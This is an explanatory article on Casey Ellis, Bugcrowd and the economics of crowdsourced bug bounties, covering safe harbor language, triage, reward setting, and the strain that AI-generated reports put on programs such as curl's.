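# Casey Ellis and the crowdsourced security model behind Bugcrowd

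## Who is Casey Ellis, and how does a program run by Bugcrowd work?

Casey Ellis is an Australian security entrepreneur who founded Bugcrowd, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers. Working in good faith and often for money, the researchers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the organisations' systems that someone could use to cause harm. Bugcrowd runs the platform, checks the reports and pays the researchers. Ellis also co-founded disclose.io, an open-source project that writes legal language for this kind of work.

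### From hourly testing to a platform

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attack on a system by hired testers, and clients have traditionally paid for the testers' time. Ellis started out in penetration testing. His USENIX speaker biography, *Casey Ellis*, lists earlier jobs as a security specialist and account manager at Vectra Corporation and as chief security officer at ScriptRock. On A Product Market Fit Show, a podcast for company founders, he described moving from testing into technical sales and then, in about 2009, starting a "white label" testing firm in Sydney. He hired the testers, and companies that had none sold the work to their own customers.

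Ellis had the idea for Bugcrowd in 2011. He started the company with Serg Belokamen, a colleague from a small consulting firm where, as SmartCompany reported, the two had sold their services by the day. At the time, large firms charged about $2,000 a day for a tester whose ability the client could not judge in advance. Bugcrowd launched in late 2012, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd*, and Ellis moved to San Francisco six months later.

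In TechTarget's *Bugcrowd CTO talks hacker feedback, vulnerability disclosure* (2023), Ellis explained that Bugcrowd began with crowdsourced penetration tests rather than bug bounties, and put "bug" in its name for marketing reasons. Buyers in 2012 were unfamiliar with the idea of a well-meaning hacker, and the easiest way to explain it was to point to Facebook's bug bounty.

Bug bounties and the practice of outsiders reporting flaws both predate Bugcrowd. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), the disclose.io project's history of its own field, dates Netscape's offer of rewards for bugs in its browser to October 1995. Ellis acknowledged in a May 2026 interview on the podcast Open Source Security that Bugcrowd invented neither practice. He does claim credit for the platform connecting outside researchers with organizations, which he hoped would gather enough creativity to find weaknesses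 before attackers did.

Ellis ran Bugcrowd until August 2017, then became chairman and chief technology officer. Hackett (2017), in *Top Hackers-For-Hire Startup Names New CEO*, reported that Ellis had spent six months looking for his replacement and preferred engineering and product strategy to finance and personnel. On his website in October 2026, Ellis described himself as founder of Bugcrowd and principal of Tall Poppy Group.

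### Four arrangements for one login page

Suppose an online shop's login page has a flaw that lets a visitor alter one request and sign in as any customer without the password. How might the shop find out?

The shop could buy a penetration test. Two testers would spend a week in March attacking the site, and the shop would pay them whether or not they found anything. If a developer introduced the flaw in April, the test would miss it.

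The company could open a vulnerability disclosure program, which is a published channel and policy for receiving reports from outsiders, with no promise of payment. A customer who notices the flaw by accident then knows where to report it and can expect thanks, or perhaps points on a leaderboard.

A bug bounty goes further than a disclosure program by paying researchers for valid reports, usually only the first to report each vulnerability. This gives strangers a reason to look for flaws, and the company owes them nothing for time spent without finding any. Either kind of program is called managed if the company has a platform such as Bugcrowd run it.

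Bugcrowd still sells penetration tests, and for some difficult targets it recruits fewer than five researchers and arranges guaranteed payment for a thorough report even if they find no flaw. But Ellis insists on distinguishing between receiving reports and paying for them. He told Open Source Security that every organisation has a disclosure program "whether they like it or not", because people will examine its systems anyway. He does not think every organisation should run a public bounty, because the prospect of money attracts low-value reports.

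### Permission to look

Testing the login page carries a legal risk because anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit unauthorised access, and a stranger has no authorisation unless the shop grants it. iTnews' *BugCrowd brings bounties to the masses*, an early article on the company, described the case of Patrick Webster, an Australian penetration tester. In 2011 Webster told his pension fund, First State Superannuation, about a flaw in its systems. The fund served him with a legal notice, which it later dropped.

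A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow a program's rules. In Bugcrowd's early days, each customer's lawyers drafted their own. Ellis recalls in *An intro to disclose.io and hacker safety*, the written version of a 2021 talk, that the resulting policies were long and dense, and that many researchers, some of them reading in a second language, could not understand them. People skimmed for the list of permitted targets and started testing, and could take on legal risk without realising it. The threat of legal trouble also kept some from reporting flaws they had found by accident.

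The remedy was template text that anyone could copy. Under *The disclose.io Terms (dioterms)*, a full safe harbor needs four things:

- authorisation under anti-hacking laws;
- exemption from anti-circumvention laws, which forbid breaking technical locks;
- exemption from any terms of service that would forbid the testing;
- a statement acknowledging good faith.

A policy that lacks one of these but still promises not to pursue good-faith researchers is a partial safe harbor. Ellis describes a partial safe harbor as permission to report and a full one as permission to hack. At the shop, a partial safe harbor covers the customer who finds the login flaw by accident, and a full one also covers the researcher who looked for it.

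The safe harbor language also has to protect the shop, or its lawyers would never sign. The Next Web's *Disclose wants to create a legal safe harbor for security researchers* reported at launch that researchers, in exchange, promise to respect the scope and the disclosure rules and to access only the minimum data they need to prove the flaw. The policy would not protect an intruder who copied the whole customer database.

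Even a full safe harbor binds only the organisation that offers it. Prosecutors can still act, and so can any other company whose systems the researcher touches. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline cases over qualifying good-faith research, but this charging policy does not prevent private lawsuits.

The disclose.io project began in 2018, though its oldest wording dates from 2014. Biographies of Ellis disagree about the date. AusCERT's *Casey Ellis* (2021) gives 2014, SANS's *Casey Ellis* gives 2016, which nothing in the record supports, and Ellis himself now puts it at "2018 or so". The best record is *The Archeology of Safe Harbor*, which relies on dated software commits and archived web pages. Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw published an early version of the text in July 2014, and the disclose.io address hosted a guidance site by December 2015.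 The present project launched on 2 August 2018, when Bugcrowd and the legal scholar Amit Elazari merged the 2014 text with Elazari's templates and language from Dropbox.

The template's influence is harder to establish. Ellis says its language contributed to the 2020 directive that requires US federal agencies to publish disclosure policies. The project's own historians list that directive but treat the legal developments of those years as context rather than evidence of the template's influence.

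### What happens to the report

Bugcrowd publishes its procedures for managed bounties in some detail. These documents are good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence of how well they work, since the company sells the service.

The shop begins by funding a rewards pool, as Bugcrowd's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, and writing a program brief. The core of the brief is its scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw the program accepts reports on. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, researchers must test only the listed targets, normally with accounts they create for the purpose, and must suspend automated tools if the site slows down. Phishing the shop's staff and flooding the site with traffic are excluded. Where the brief and the general terms conflict, the brief takes precedence.

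The shop also decides who may look for bugs. Anyone on the platform can join a public program, while a private one admits only invited researchers. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) reports that public programs draw more researchers and more reports, potentially with a higher share of low-value ones, while private programs yield fewer but potentially better reports. Bugcrowd said in an earlier press release that roughly 80% of crowdsourced programs were private, so the programs outsiders can see may be a small and unusual part of the business.

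Bugcrowd uses matching software called CrowdMatch to choose which researchers to invite to private programs. According to Bugcrowd's *Demystifying private invitations for hackers*, the software considers a researcher's valid reports, the severity of those reports, the researcher's accuracy, and skill tags that fit the target, over a 180-day window. Valid duplicates and reports to unpaid programs also count. The company does not disclose the exact weighting, but it advises newcomers to do well in public programs first.

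A researcher who finds the login flaw files a report on the platform, ideally with a screenshot or video as proof. The report starts with the status "new". Bugcrowd then triages it, which means checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported, and how serious it is. A Bugcrowd engineer reproduces the flaw and looks for earlier reports of it. If the report passes, its status changes to "triaged" and the shop decides whether to accept it. Bugcrowd advises researchers to send a polite query if nothing has happened by the seventh business day. The company may close a report if the researcher leaves a question unanswered for seven days.

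A researcher who reports a flaw that someone else has already reported is not paid, however good the work. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* limits how customers can use this rule. A customer that rejects a report as a duplicate must identify the earlier report, and if it claims to have already known about the flaw from its own work, it must give Bugcrowd a record for comparison. It also cannot reject a report as a duplicate of a flaw it has marked as fixed. If the flaw can still be exploited, someone has bypassed the fix, and the new report can earn its own reward.

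Bugcrowd rates severity from P1 to P5 and bases the rating on its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a public list of common flaws first released in 2016. The login examples here come from the March 2021 edition, Bugcrowd (2021). The company has since revised the list, as in *VRT Update (1.19.1)*. The general meanings of the ratings follow Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority*.

| Rating | General meaning | Example at a login page |
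|---|---|---|
| P1, critical | An ordinary user gains administrator powers, runs code on the server or steals money | Bypassing the login altogether |
| P2, high | Damage to the security of the software and the processes it supports | Taking over an account through a badly configured "sign in with" service |
| P3, medium | Harm to several users, with little or no action on their part | Getting past the second step of a two-step login |
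| P4, low | Harm to single users, under significant preconditions | No limit on the number of login attempts |
| P5, informational | A weakness nobody can exploit, or a risk the owner accepts | No puzzle to screen out automated visitors |

The shop's flaw is a P1, but that rating is only a baseline, and the program owner decides the final priority. A low rating can understate the risk, because researchers sometimes chain two or three minor flaws into a serious attack. A rating also doesn't guarantee payment. The 2021 taxonomy rates a missing limit on login attempts as P4, while the Standard Disclosure Terms list much the same weakness among those that usually earn nothing unless the researcher can show a chained attack.

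To earn the reward, the researcher must be the first eligible person to report the issue, and the issue must lead to a change in code or configuration. Bugcrowd tells customers to pay when they accept a report as "unresolved", meaning valid and awaiting repair, so payment can come before the fix. The researcher receives the whole bounty. Reports marked "informational" describe genuine issues that the owner will not fix. Bugcrowd's guide for customers lists these as accepted, while *Understanding substates*, its guide for researchers, lists them as rejected. Under the standard terms, the researcher has no claim to a reward for them because the code does not change.

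*Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, describes how Sophos handled a serious flaw in its firewall. Researchers at the German firm Code White reported the flaw through Bugcrowd at 22:48 UTC on 4 May 2020. Sophos reproduced it about thirteen and a half hours later and released a first automatic fix that same day. On 16 May a Code White researcher reported a possible way round the fix, and on 21 May Sophos switched off the affected feature. Code White published its account on 13 July, in coordination with Sophos.

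That last step is separate from the first, although people call both "disclosure". Ellis prefers to call the private message to the organisation "reporting" and the later public account, which warns users and teaches other developers what to avoid, "publishing". Between the two, he cares most about giving the vendor notice. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Casey Ellis on How AI Is Reshaping Vulnerability Research and Patching* (2026), he advised researchers who plan to publish in 90 days to tell the vendor so and to check in on day 45. Publishing without warning gets a vendor's attention, but it exposes users. He treats the 90 days as flexible, because nobody can patch every implanted heart device in that time, while the owner of a website can usually move faster.

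Researchers in a Bugcrowd program have less freedom than that advice suggests. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure for new public programs, but its version allows researchers to publish only after the flaw is fixed and the owner agrees. If a program's brief is unclear, they may not publish at all. The disclose.io templates are less restrictive because they also allow publication after a stated period ends. A researcher who reports the login flaw through the program gives up some control over publication in return for legal protection and a chance of payment.

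### Setting the reward

Bugcrowd encourages customers to publish a minimum reward for each rating. To explain how to set the reward for a P1, the top rating, Ellis compares the customer's security to a fireproof safe, which its maker rates by the heat it can withstand. Suppose the shop offers $10,000, receives several critical reports and fixes the flaws, and then fewer reports come in. In Ellis's view, the shop's security has now earned a higher rating, as a safe would by withstanding more heat, and the shop should raise the reward to attract people for whom $10,000 was not worth the trouble. It then repeats the process.

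This amounts to a price test. If capable people know about a $10,000 reward and nobody collects it, finding a critical flaw probably takes more than $10,000 worth of effort. But reports also stop when researchers get bored or another program pays better, and a lack of reports doesn't show which of these is the cause. Raising the reward is a reasonable response to most of them, so the rule may be more useful for setting rewards than for measuring security.

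Researchers can earn far less than a program's advertised maximum. In 2025 Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows endpoint product, but it paid a total of $9,600 for seven valid reports on that product, with no single reward above $2,000. About 420 researchers took part in the program that year, and Sophos paid $59,400 for some 52 reports, so at most about one in eight participants could have earned anything. Sophos says flaws in its firewall have become harder to exploit over time, as one would expect from Ellis's account.

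From the public launch of its Bugcrowd program on 14 December 2017 to early 2026, Sophos received 7,091 submissions and paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities, about 19%. The other 81% include duplicates, which can describe real flaws that someone else reported first, as well as out-of-scope reports, false positives and flaws that were already public. Sophos gives no breakdown. Rewards came to $599,695, or roughly $447 for each paid vulnerability. That average leaves out Bugcrowd's fees and the hours staff spent on unpaid reports.

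## Why would many outside researchers find what a few consultants miss?

Ellis's argument for the crowd starts with the attackers. In a 2025 interview, ReversingLabs' *The State of Vulnerability Management*, he said that defenders have to outsmart a crowd of adversaries with varied skills and motives, but that companies expected to manage this with "someone being paid by the hour" and whatever automation they had. He said "the math is wrong". In *The Bounty Mindset*, a CyberPsych podcast episode on the psychology of bug hunters, he called the contest "one versus infinity", however clever the defenders are. He argued that a company facing an army of adversaries needs an army of allies.

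Ellis usually tells this as the story of how Bugcrowd began, but it breaks down into four steps:

1. Attackers are many, and they differ in skills and motives.
2. They profit only if they succeed and can search for as long as they like, while a consultant earns the same fee whatever the search turns up.
3. Good-faith researchers resemble attackers in skill and creativity.
4. So a large, varied group that earns money only for results will come closer than a few consultants to finding what attackers would find.

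Paying for results gives researchers something like an attacker's motive, and it also makes a crowd affordable. SmartCompany, in an early article that also advertised Bugcrowd's start-up accelerator, described the company's premise as "pay for results not hours". At the article's rate of $2,000 a day for a consultant, the online shop's two testers would cost $20,000 for their week, and fifty testers would cost $500,000. Under a bounty, fifty people can search and the shop pays only the first to report the flaw. The other forty-nine aren't paid for their searches, which is a standing complaint about the model.

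The claim that researchers resemble attackers rests mostly on Ellis's own experience. He says he has always enjoyed thinking like a criminal without wanting to be one, and he compares researchers and attackers to locksmiths and burglars. He also describes variety among the researchers. Some specialise in one kind of flaw and look for it everywhere, while others start with the outcome they want and work backwards from it. A few are older system administrators who have a knack for finding flaws but have never worked in security.

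Ellis's best example comes from 2015 and 2016, when, as he told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, some hunters stopped attacking companies' main websites and looked for servers the companies had forgotten they owned, often left over from an acquisition. He said this earned some people a couple of million dollars a year. Security professionals already knew that companies lost track of their own systems, but the hunters made the problem hard to ignore, and vendors then built tools to automate the search.

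Real attackers are often not very inventive. Ellis told ReversingLabs that some groups now spray the whole internet with attacks to see what works, and that intruders keep getting into telecoms companies through 15-year-old software on devices at the edge of the network. A scanner can find software that old, if someone runs it and acts on the result. Researchers in a Bugcrowd program also can't phish staff or test systems outside its scope, as a criminal would. The case for a crowd is therefore strongest for flaws that scanners and standard checklists miss.

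### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

Suppose each tester who examines the shop's flawed login page has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If the testers work independently, so that each person's chance is the same whether or not the others fail, the probability that at least one of *n* testers succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The figures in this example are made up.

| Who searches | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
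|---|---|
| One tester | 5% |
| Two independent testers | 10% |
| Fifty testers who all search the same way | 5% |
| Fifty testers using ten independent methods, five people to each | 40% |
| Fifty independent testers | 92% |

The last three rows each have fifty people. If all fifty run the same tool with the same settings, they succeed or fail together, so forty-nine of them add nothing. Ten people using ten different methods would do exactly as well as fifty people using those same ten methods.

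An experienced consultant with a week to spend could have a much better chance of finding a flaw than the 5% assumed in the table. Two independent consultants would match the fifty-person crowd if each had about a 72% chance, which is not absurd for a common type of flaw. A few good consultants may therefore do as well as a crowd on ordinary flaws.

But suppose a flaw is rare, and only one researcher in 100 has the background to find it. Even that person succeeds only half the time. Two consultants drawn at random then have about a 1% chance of finding it between them. If neither has the background, buying a second week of their time doesn't help. Two hundred people drawn at random have about a 63% chance of finding it.

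This example puts numbers on Ellis's complaint about the math. If 200 attackers with the same spread of skills also examine the page, they too have a 63% chance of finding the flaw. A shop that relied on its two consultants would almost always have missed what those attackers found. If the shop had first invited its own crowd of 200 and fixed what they reported, the chance of the attackers finding a flaw the crowd had missed would fall to about 23%.

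But the shop needs 200 people mostly because it doesn't know which ones are specialists. If it did, it could hire two of them and have a 75% chance, better than the whole crowd. And a crowd of 200 in which nobody has the right background has no chance. This gives some importance to another part of Bugcrowd's early pitch. SmartCompany reported that the company also wanted to help testers build a reputation, since a platform that sees their results can check whether they are any good. That record helps a customer find the rare specialist without inviting everyone.

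### Do more people find more?

The argument depends on whether researchers differ from one another and search independently. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked for evidence in the rewards from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a competitor of Bugcrowd. Across those programs, the number of rewarded bugs was proportional to the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers would have about 2.14 times as many rewarded bugs.

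The curve is weaker evidence for adding researchers than it looks. The data consist of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably don't appear in them. If everyone in the count has found at least one bug, the total is bound to rise with the count. Large companies with a lot of software may also have more flaws and attract more researchers, in which case neither number causes the other. A given company can't use the curve to work out what it would gain by inviting more people.

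In the same study, the frequency with which a researcher reached a *k*th bug within a single program fell as *k*^−1.85, while the researcher's total reward rose as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as *k*^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it is about 35% of its level at the first. Across all programs, the expected payoff rose slightly, as *k*^0.19. A researcher therefore does better by moving to a new program than by continuing to search an old one.

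Maillart and colleagues read this as support for an earlier theory of software testing, in which each person brings particular skills and habits, finds the bugs that suit them, and then struggles to find more. If they are right, a new person is worth more than extra hours from the old one, which would be a sound argument against hiring the same two consultants every year. They recommend that programs put their effort into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping past performers. But they had no data on how long anyone searched, so they can't distinguish researchers who had run out of ideas from those who had left for better pay.

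A varied crowd would also add little if a few people found all the bugs. Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, examined 4,756 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, all in open-source software. About 80% of the reports came from 20% of the reporters, but first-time reporters still contributed significantly. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, similarly found that the typical recipient in the reward programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers had earned only one reward. These patterns fit Ellis's picture of many people who each see something different, but the most prolific reporters might have found the newcomers' bugs a month later anyway.

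### Does paying for results bring in the right people?

Google tripled some of its top rewards in July 2024, which let its own researchers measure the effect of higher rewards. The maximum for the most sensitive targets, which Google calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using data on 957 separate vulnerabilities from 487 researchers.

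Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the reward increase (95% confidence interval about 4 to 22), compared with a previous average of roughly 37. Doubling the average payment would bring only about 20% more bugs overall, but top-tier and exceptional reports rose much more. Tier 0 finds went from about six in the 18 months before the increase to about 20 in the six months after it, and reports that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. Google programs that had not changed their advertised rewards showed no significant increase.

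Six bugs is a small base for a tenfold increase in the monthly rate, and the share of bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity did not rise significantly. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products that October, which may have drawn attention of its own.

Still, Wang and colleagues could see who had found the extra bugs. The number of newcomers each month barely changed, and most of them never found a bug, but a few very productive people joined and the veterans turned towards high-value targets. This evidence supports Ellis's view that rewards for results can move skilled people towards the flaws that matter. But the money worked by attracting and redirecting a few capable people. The invented shop would likewise gain more from two specialists than from another hundred sign-ups.

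### Are the searches independent?

Duplicate reports are the most visible sign that researchers find the same bugs. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) described a recent increase in duplicate security reports for Firefox and researchers racing Mozilla's automated tools to the same bugs. Mozilla responded by giving its internal tools seven days to find an issue first. It said it wanted outsiders to do original research rather than repeat the results of existing open-source tools.

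Duplicate reports are ambiguous. If fifty people using different methods all report the same flaw, it was probably easy to find, and the program may be running short of easy ones. If they all ran the same scanner, they are closer to one searcher, and their failure to report other flaws is only weak evidence that none exist. Mozilla's complaint about replicated tools suggests that shared scanners explain at least some of the increase. AI models could have the same effect if most hunters end up asking the same few models the same questions.

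Something similar happened with forgotten servers in 2015 and 2016. A few hunters had a method of finding them that nobody else was using, and it paid extremely well until vendors turned it into a product. The product helped companies, but the crowd loses the advantage of a different method once everyone copies it, so a program keeps needing new methods as well as new people.

### Against consultants directly

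None of the studies above compares a crowd with a team of consultants on the same system. Maillart and colleagues compare different bounty programs, Wang and colleagues compare one program before and after it raised its rewards, and the work on vulnerability reporters doesn't include consultants either.

The browser study comes closest to comparing outside researchers with consultants, but it compares them with employees instead. Finifter and colleagues found that over three years Chrome's program cost about $580,000 for 501 rewards (roughly $1,160 each), and Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190 (roughly $3,000 each). Reports from the programs accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The researchers judged both programs economically efficient compared with hiring full-time security researchers.

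Outsiders supplied about a quarter of the known flaws at a good price. This is a good case for adding a bounty to an in-house security team, but we can infer little from it about replacing the team, and even less about consultants, who come for a week or two and cost more per day. Browsers are also unusually good targets for a crowd because anyone can download one and test it at home, and both Chrome and Firefox are built largely on public source code.

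The direct claim that crowds beat consultants comes from Gray's introduction to a sponsor interview with Ellis in *Are bug bounties more effective than pentesting?* Gray said that Bugcrowd's programs were cheaper than a penetration test and found more actionable issues in web and mobile applications, but did not give the number of programs, their prices or the number of issues found. The claim deserves about as much weight as any other sponsored claim about the sponsor's product.

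Even honest customer accounts could mislead about whether a crowd finds more than consultants do. A company often buys a penetration test first and opens a bounty later. The crowd then finds only flaws that the consultants missed or that developers added later, and the customer never learns what the crowd would have missed if it had gone first. The order also puts the crowd at a disadvantage, because the consultants have already removed the easy flaws.

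### What the hourly fee buys

In *Combining the Power of Builders and Breakers*, Ellis (2018) called the prevailing approach to security assessment "inherently flawed". Paying by the hour has the weakness he describes, but it also provides some things that paying for results does not.

One problem is coverage. A consultant who tests the shop's password-reset form and finds nothing will write that down, but a bounty hunter has no reason to, so the shop can't tell a sound form from one that nobody tried. In the invented example, if only ten of the fifty researchers test the login page, the chance of finding the flaw drops from 92% to 40% without the shop knowing.

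Outside researchers also drift away from older programs. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then declined, so that a program ten times as old produced bugs at about 40% of the earlier rate. In their simplest model, each new program that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Ellis's researchers can stop whenever they like, even if the attackers he describes keep searching. A contract keeps someone working on the dull parts of the system until the agreed date.

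Consultants can also see more than outsiders. An outsider has to infer how the login page works from its responses, while a consultant can ask for the source code and read the faulty line. The shop can also give the consultant an employee's account to test what an intruder could do with a stolen staff password on internal systems that it would never open to the public. Most attackers don't have the source code either, so Ellis could fairly reply that the crowd imitates them better. But the shop wants to find the flaw before attackers do, and it gains nothing by limiting its testers to what attackers can see.

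Consultants are also easier to hold accountable. The shop knows them by name, has a contract with their employer if something goes wrong, and receives a report it can show an auditor. A private program with vetted researchers offers some of the same assurance, but its crowd is smaller and probably less varied. The small teams with guaranteed pay that Bugcrowd recruits for difficult targets are even more like hired consultants, though Bugcrowd can choose them from a much larger pool.

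## Where does the model fail, and how does Ellis answer his critics?

Bounties are cheap for customers because researchers aren't paid for searches that find nothing. Critics have long objected to this. They also say that many organisations can't fix the flaws researchers find, that rewards attract worthless reports, and, most recently, that AI can find the flaws instead. Ellis concedes much of this.

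### Unpaid searches

Suppose 50 people each spend 20 hours on the invented shop's bounty, and together they find ten flaws worth $1,000 each. The shop pays $10,000 for 1,000 hours of work, an average of $10 an hour. If ten different people find the flaws, each of them makes $50 an hour and the other 40 make nothing. If the three best researchers find all ten, 47 people make nothing.

Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens made the labour critique at length in *Bounty Everything*, a 2022 report for the research institute Data & Society. They interviewed hackers and described bounty work as piecework, without the job security that a company's own security staff have.

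Confidentiality rules can make an unpaid search worth even less to a researcher, who may still want to publish the work to impress an employer. Under Bugcrowd's publication rules, the researcher may never be able to publish it if the owner decides not to fix the flaw.

Casey Ellis has spoken more about a related complaint, from full-time hunters who lose income when companies stop making the mistakes those hunters specialise in finding. He told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that making flaws harder to find is the point of the work, and that some people arrive expecting a gold rush. He also said that altruism was waning among full-time hunters, partly because they worry about what AI will do to their earnings. He wants programs to keep raising rewards as flaws get harder to find, though he admits that they are holding off while their queues are so full of low-quality reports.

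Higher rewards would help the winners. If the shop doubles its reward to $2,000, the average rises to $20 an hour, but at least 40 people still earn nothing. If the larger reward also attracts 50 more people who search for just as long and find nothing new, the average falls back to $10.

On Open Source Security, Ellis listed prestige, protecting people, patriotism and the pleasure of a puzzle as motives alongside profit. An engineer with a salary may be happy to hunt at weekends for $10 an hour, but that is a poor defence of the model for someone who relies on that income for rent. Bugcrowd's guaranteed fees avoid the problem, but only for the few hunters it picks.

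### Reports that nobody fixes

Katie Moussouris, who helped start bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon and founded Luta Security, has long argued that organisations should build the capacity to fix flaws before they pay strangers to find more. If an organisation can fix five flaws a month and its bounty program finds twenty a month, after a year it will have a list of 180 unfixed flaws that anyone who steals it could use to break in.

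HackerOne's data suggest that this happens in practice. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, its chief executive, Kara Sprague (2026), wrote that teams on the platform had cut the time to fix critical vulnerabilities by roughly 70% in a year, yet the backlog of unresolved critical bugs had grown. She attributed the delay to the steps before repair, such as confirming that a flaw is real and deciding who should deal with it. HackerOne sells vulnerability discovery, so a growing backlog doesn't reflect especially well on its business.

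In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) explains the lag by comparing the consequences of failure for each side. An attacker whose automated system fires 1,000 attacks can ignore 997 failures, but a defender who installs one bad patch can take down payroll or a hospital. Defenders' changes therefore wait for testing, compliance, procurement and "twelve people in four time zones agreeing on one Jira ticket". In his view, AI widens the gap because an attacker can release an autonomous agent into a large company's network, while the company can't safely let one rewrite its firewall rules.

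If committees are the bottleneck, buying more reports won't help much, and a fix can temporarily increase the danger. Ellis gave Open Source Security the example of curl, a free data-transfer tool that other software makers build into their products. When curl publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Meanwhile, every company that ships curl has to check that the update doesn't break its own product.

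Ellis has reservations about public bounties similar to Moussouris's. But he opposes refusing all vulnerability reports, a practice he calls "ostrich risk management".

### What happened at curl

The curl maintainers have tried paying for vulnerability reports, not paying for them, and refusing them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has documented the results on his blog and in weekly emails.

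The curl bounty opened on HackerOne in April 2019 and worked well for years. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and just over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. But in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) complained that by July 2025 only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine, and about 20% were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written text. Every report occupied three or four of the seven team members for 30 minutes to three hours each.

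At those rates, the team had to spend between 30 and 240 combined hours reading 20 reports to find one vulnerability. That time was probably worth more than the $1,150 reward, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but Stenberg found that this meant little to newcomers, who could open another account the next week. He considered charging a refundable fee for each report but thought it too hostile for an open project. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

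Ellis told Open Source Security that Stenberg was right, though many people had expected him to be angry. He said Bugcrowd had seen people doctor screenshots to fake a flaw as early as 2014 or 2015. The year before, he had been calmer about AI. In TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, he said that Bugcrowd was receiving 500 more submissions a week and that most submissions involved AI. He said slop had not yet risen significantly, but he expected that it probably would.

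The reports improved after curl stopped paying for them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (April 2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. Yet reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI. Ellis attributes part of the improvement to the missing reward, which changed who submitted reports. That is plausible, but AI models also became much better at finding flaws over the same months, and we can't separate the two causes from curl's experience. The increase in reports does undermine the hope that a project can reduce its workload by refusing to pay.

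curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported that the team was rested, customers were unaffected and there were no emergencies. He didn't know whether attackers had gained an advantage, but said he would be surprised if they had. The quiet month is only weak evidence against Ellis's warning about ostriches, because a careful attacker with a secret flaw would also try to go unnoticed.

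The reports came back. The October release of curl disclosed 24 vulnerabilities. About ten new reports arrived each day the following week, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. At the low end of his 2025 estimate of the time each report takes, that is about 15 hours of work a day. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Stenberg (2026) said in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. On 5 December, he had 19 more vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

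### An hour to disprove each report

A large company can hire more people than curl can, but it faces the same problem. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) relays figures from a conference talk by Joe Miller on Microsoft's reporting queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw didn't exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%.

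The wasted work grew even though the quality of the reports improved. At the lower rate, Microsoft still receives about 2,400 reports a month with nothing to fix. If each takes an hour, that is 2,400 hours, or the full-time work of about 15 engineers. With a tenth of the submissions, such reports would have taken only about 420 hours, even if they made up 42% of the total.

Ellis traces the trouble to a principle behind the triage queues he helped build at Bugcrowd, which was that triage must never dismiss a real vulnerability. Checking a false alarm takes an hour, but wrongly rejecting a report leaves the flaw in place and discourages the researcher from reporting again, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. He still believes in the principle, but says the industry built too much around it, because every plausible report now gets a skilled person's time.

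A hypothetical example shows why he is reluctant to give it up. If an hour of triage costs the shop $100 and a missed flaw would cost it $50,000, it is worth checking any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being real, which includes even very poor ones. This rule fails when the shop can't buy enough hours at $100, because each hour spent on a doubtful report then delays a better one. Curl's volunteers ran short of hours long before Microsoft could.

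He also accepts some of the blame. In *Needle problem?* he writes that he helped build much of the industry on selling security to people who didn't care about it. Sellers competed on volume, which squeezed their profit margins, and they made up for this with more volume. Ellis connects this history to the recent wave of programs that have paused, closed or gone private. His admission is somewhat more credible because he has little to gain from it.

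Many programs now limit AI-assisted reports, restrict researchers with low reputations or accept only one report at a time. Ellis tolerates these limits as a temporary measure but rejects them as a lasting solution, because a real flaw is a risk no matter who found it. He would rather educate researchers, give them better tools and repair the triage process.

That objection is stronger against a ban than against a prioritized queue. Sprague says HackerOne now puts researchers with a record of valid, reproducible reports at the front, while others wait longer. A newcomer who finds a real flaw can still report it, but newcomers bear most of the delay, and a crowd needs them if it is to keep finding different flaws. If submissions grow faster than triage for long enough, researchers at the back of the queue are effectively shut out.

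### When anyone with a model can find the flaw

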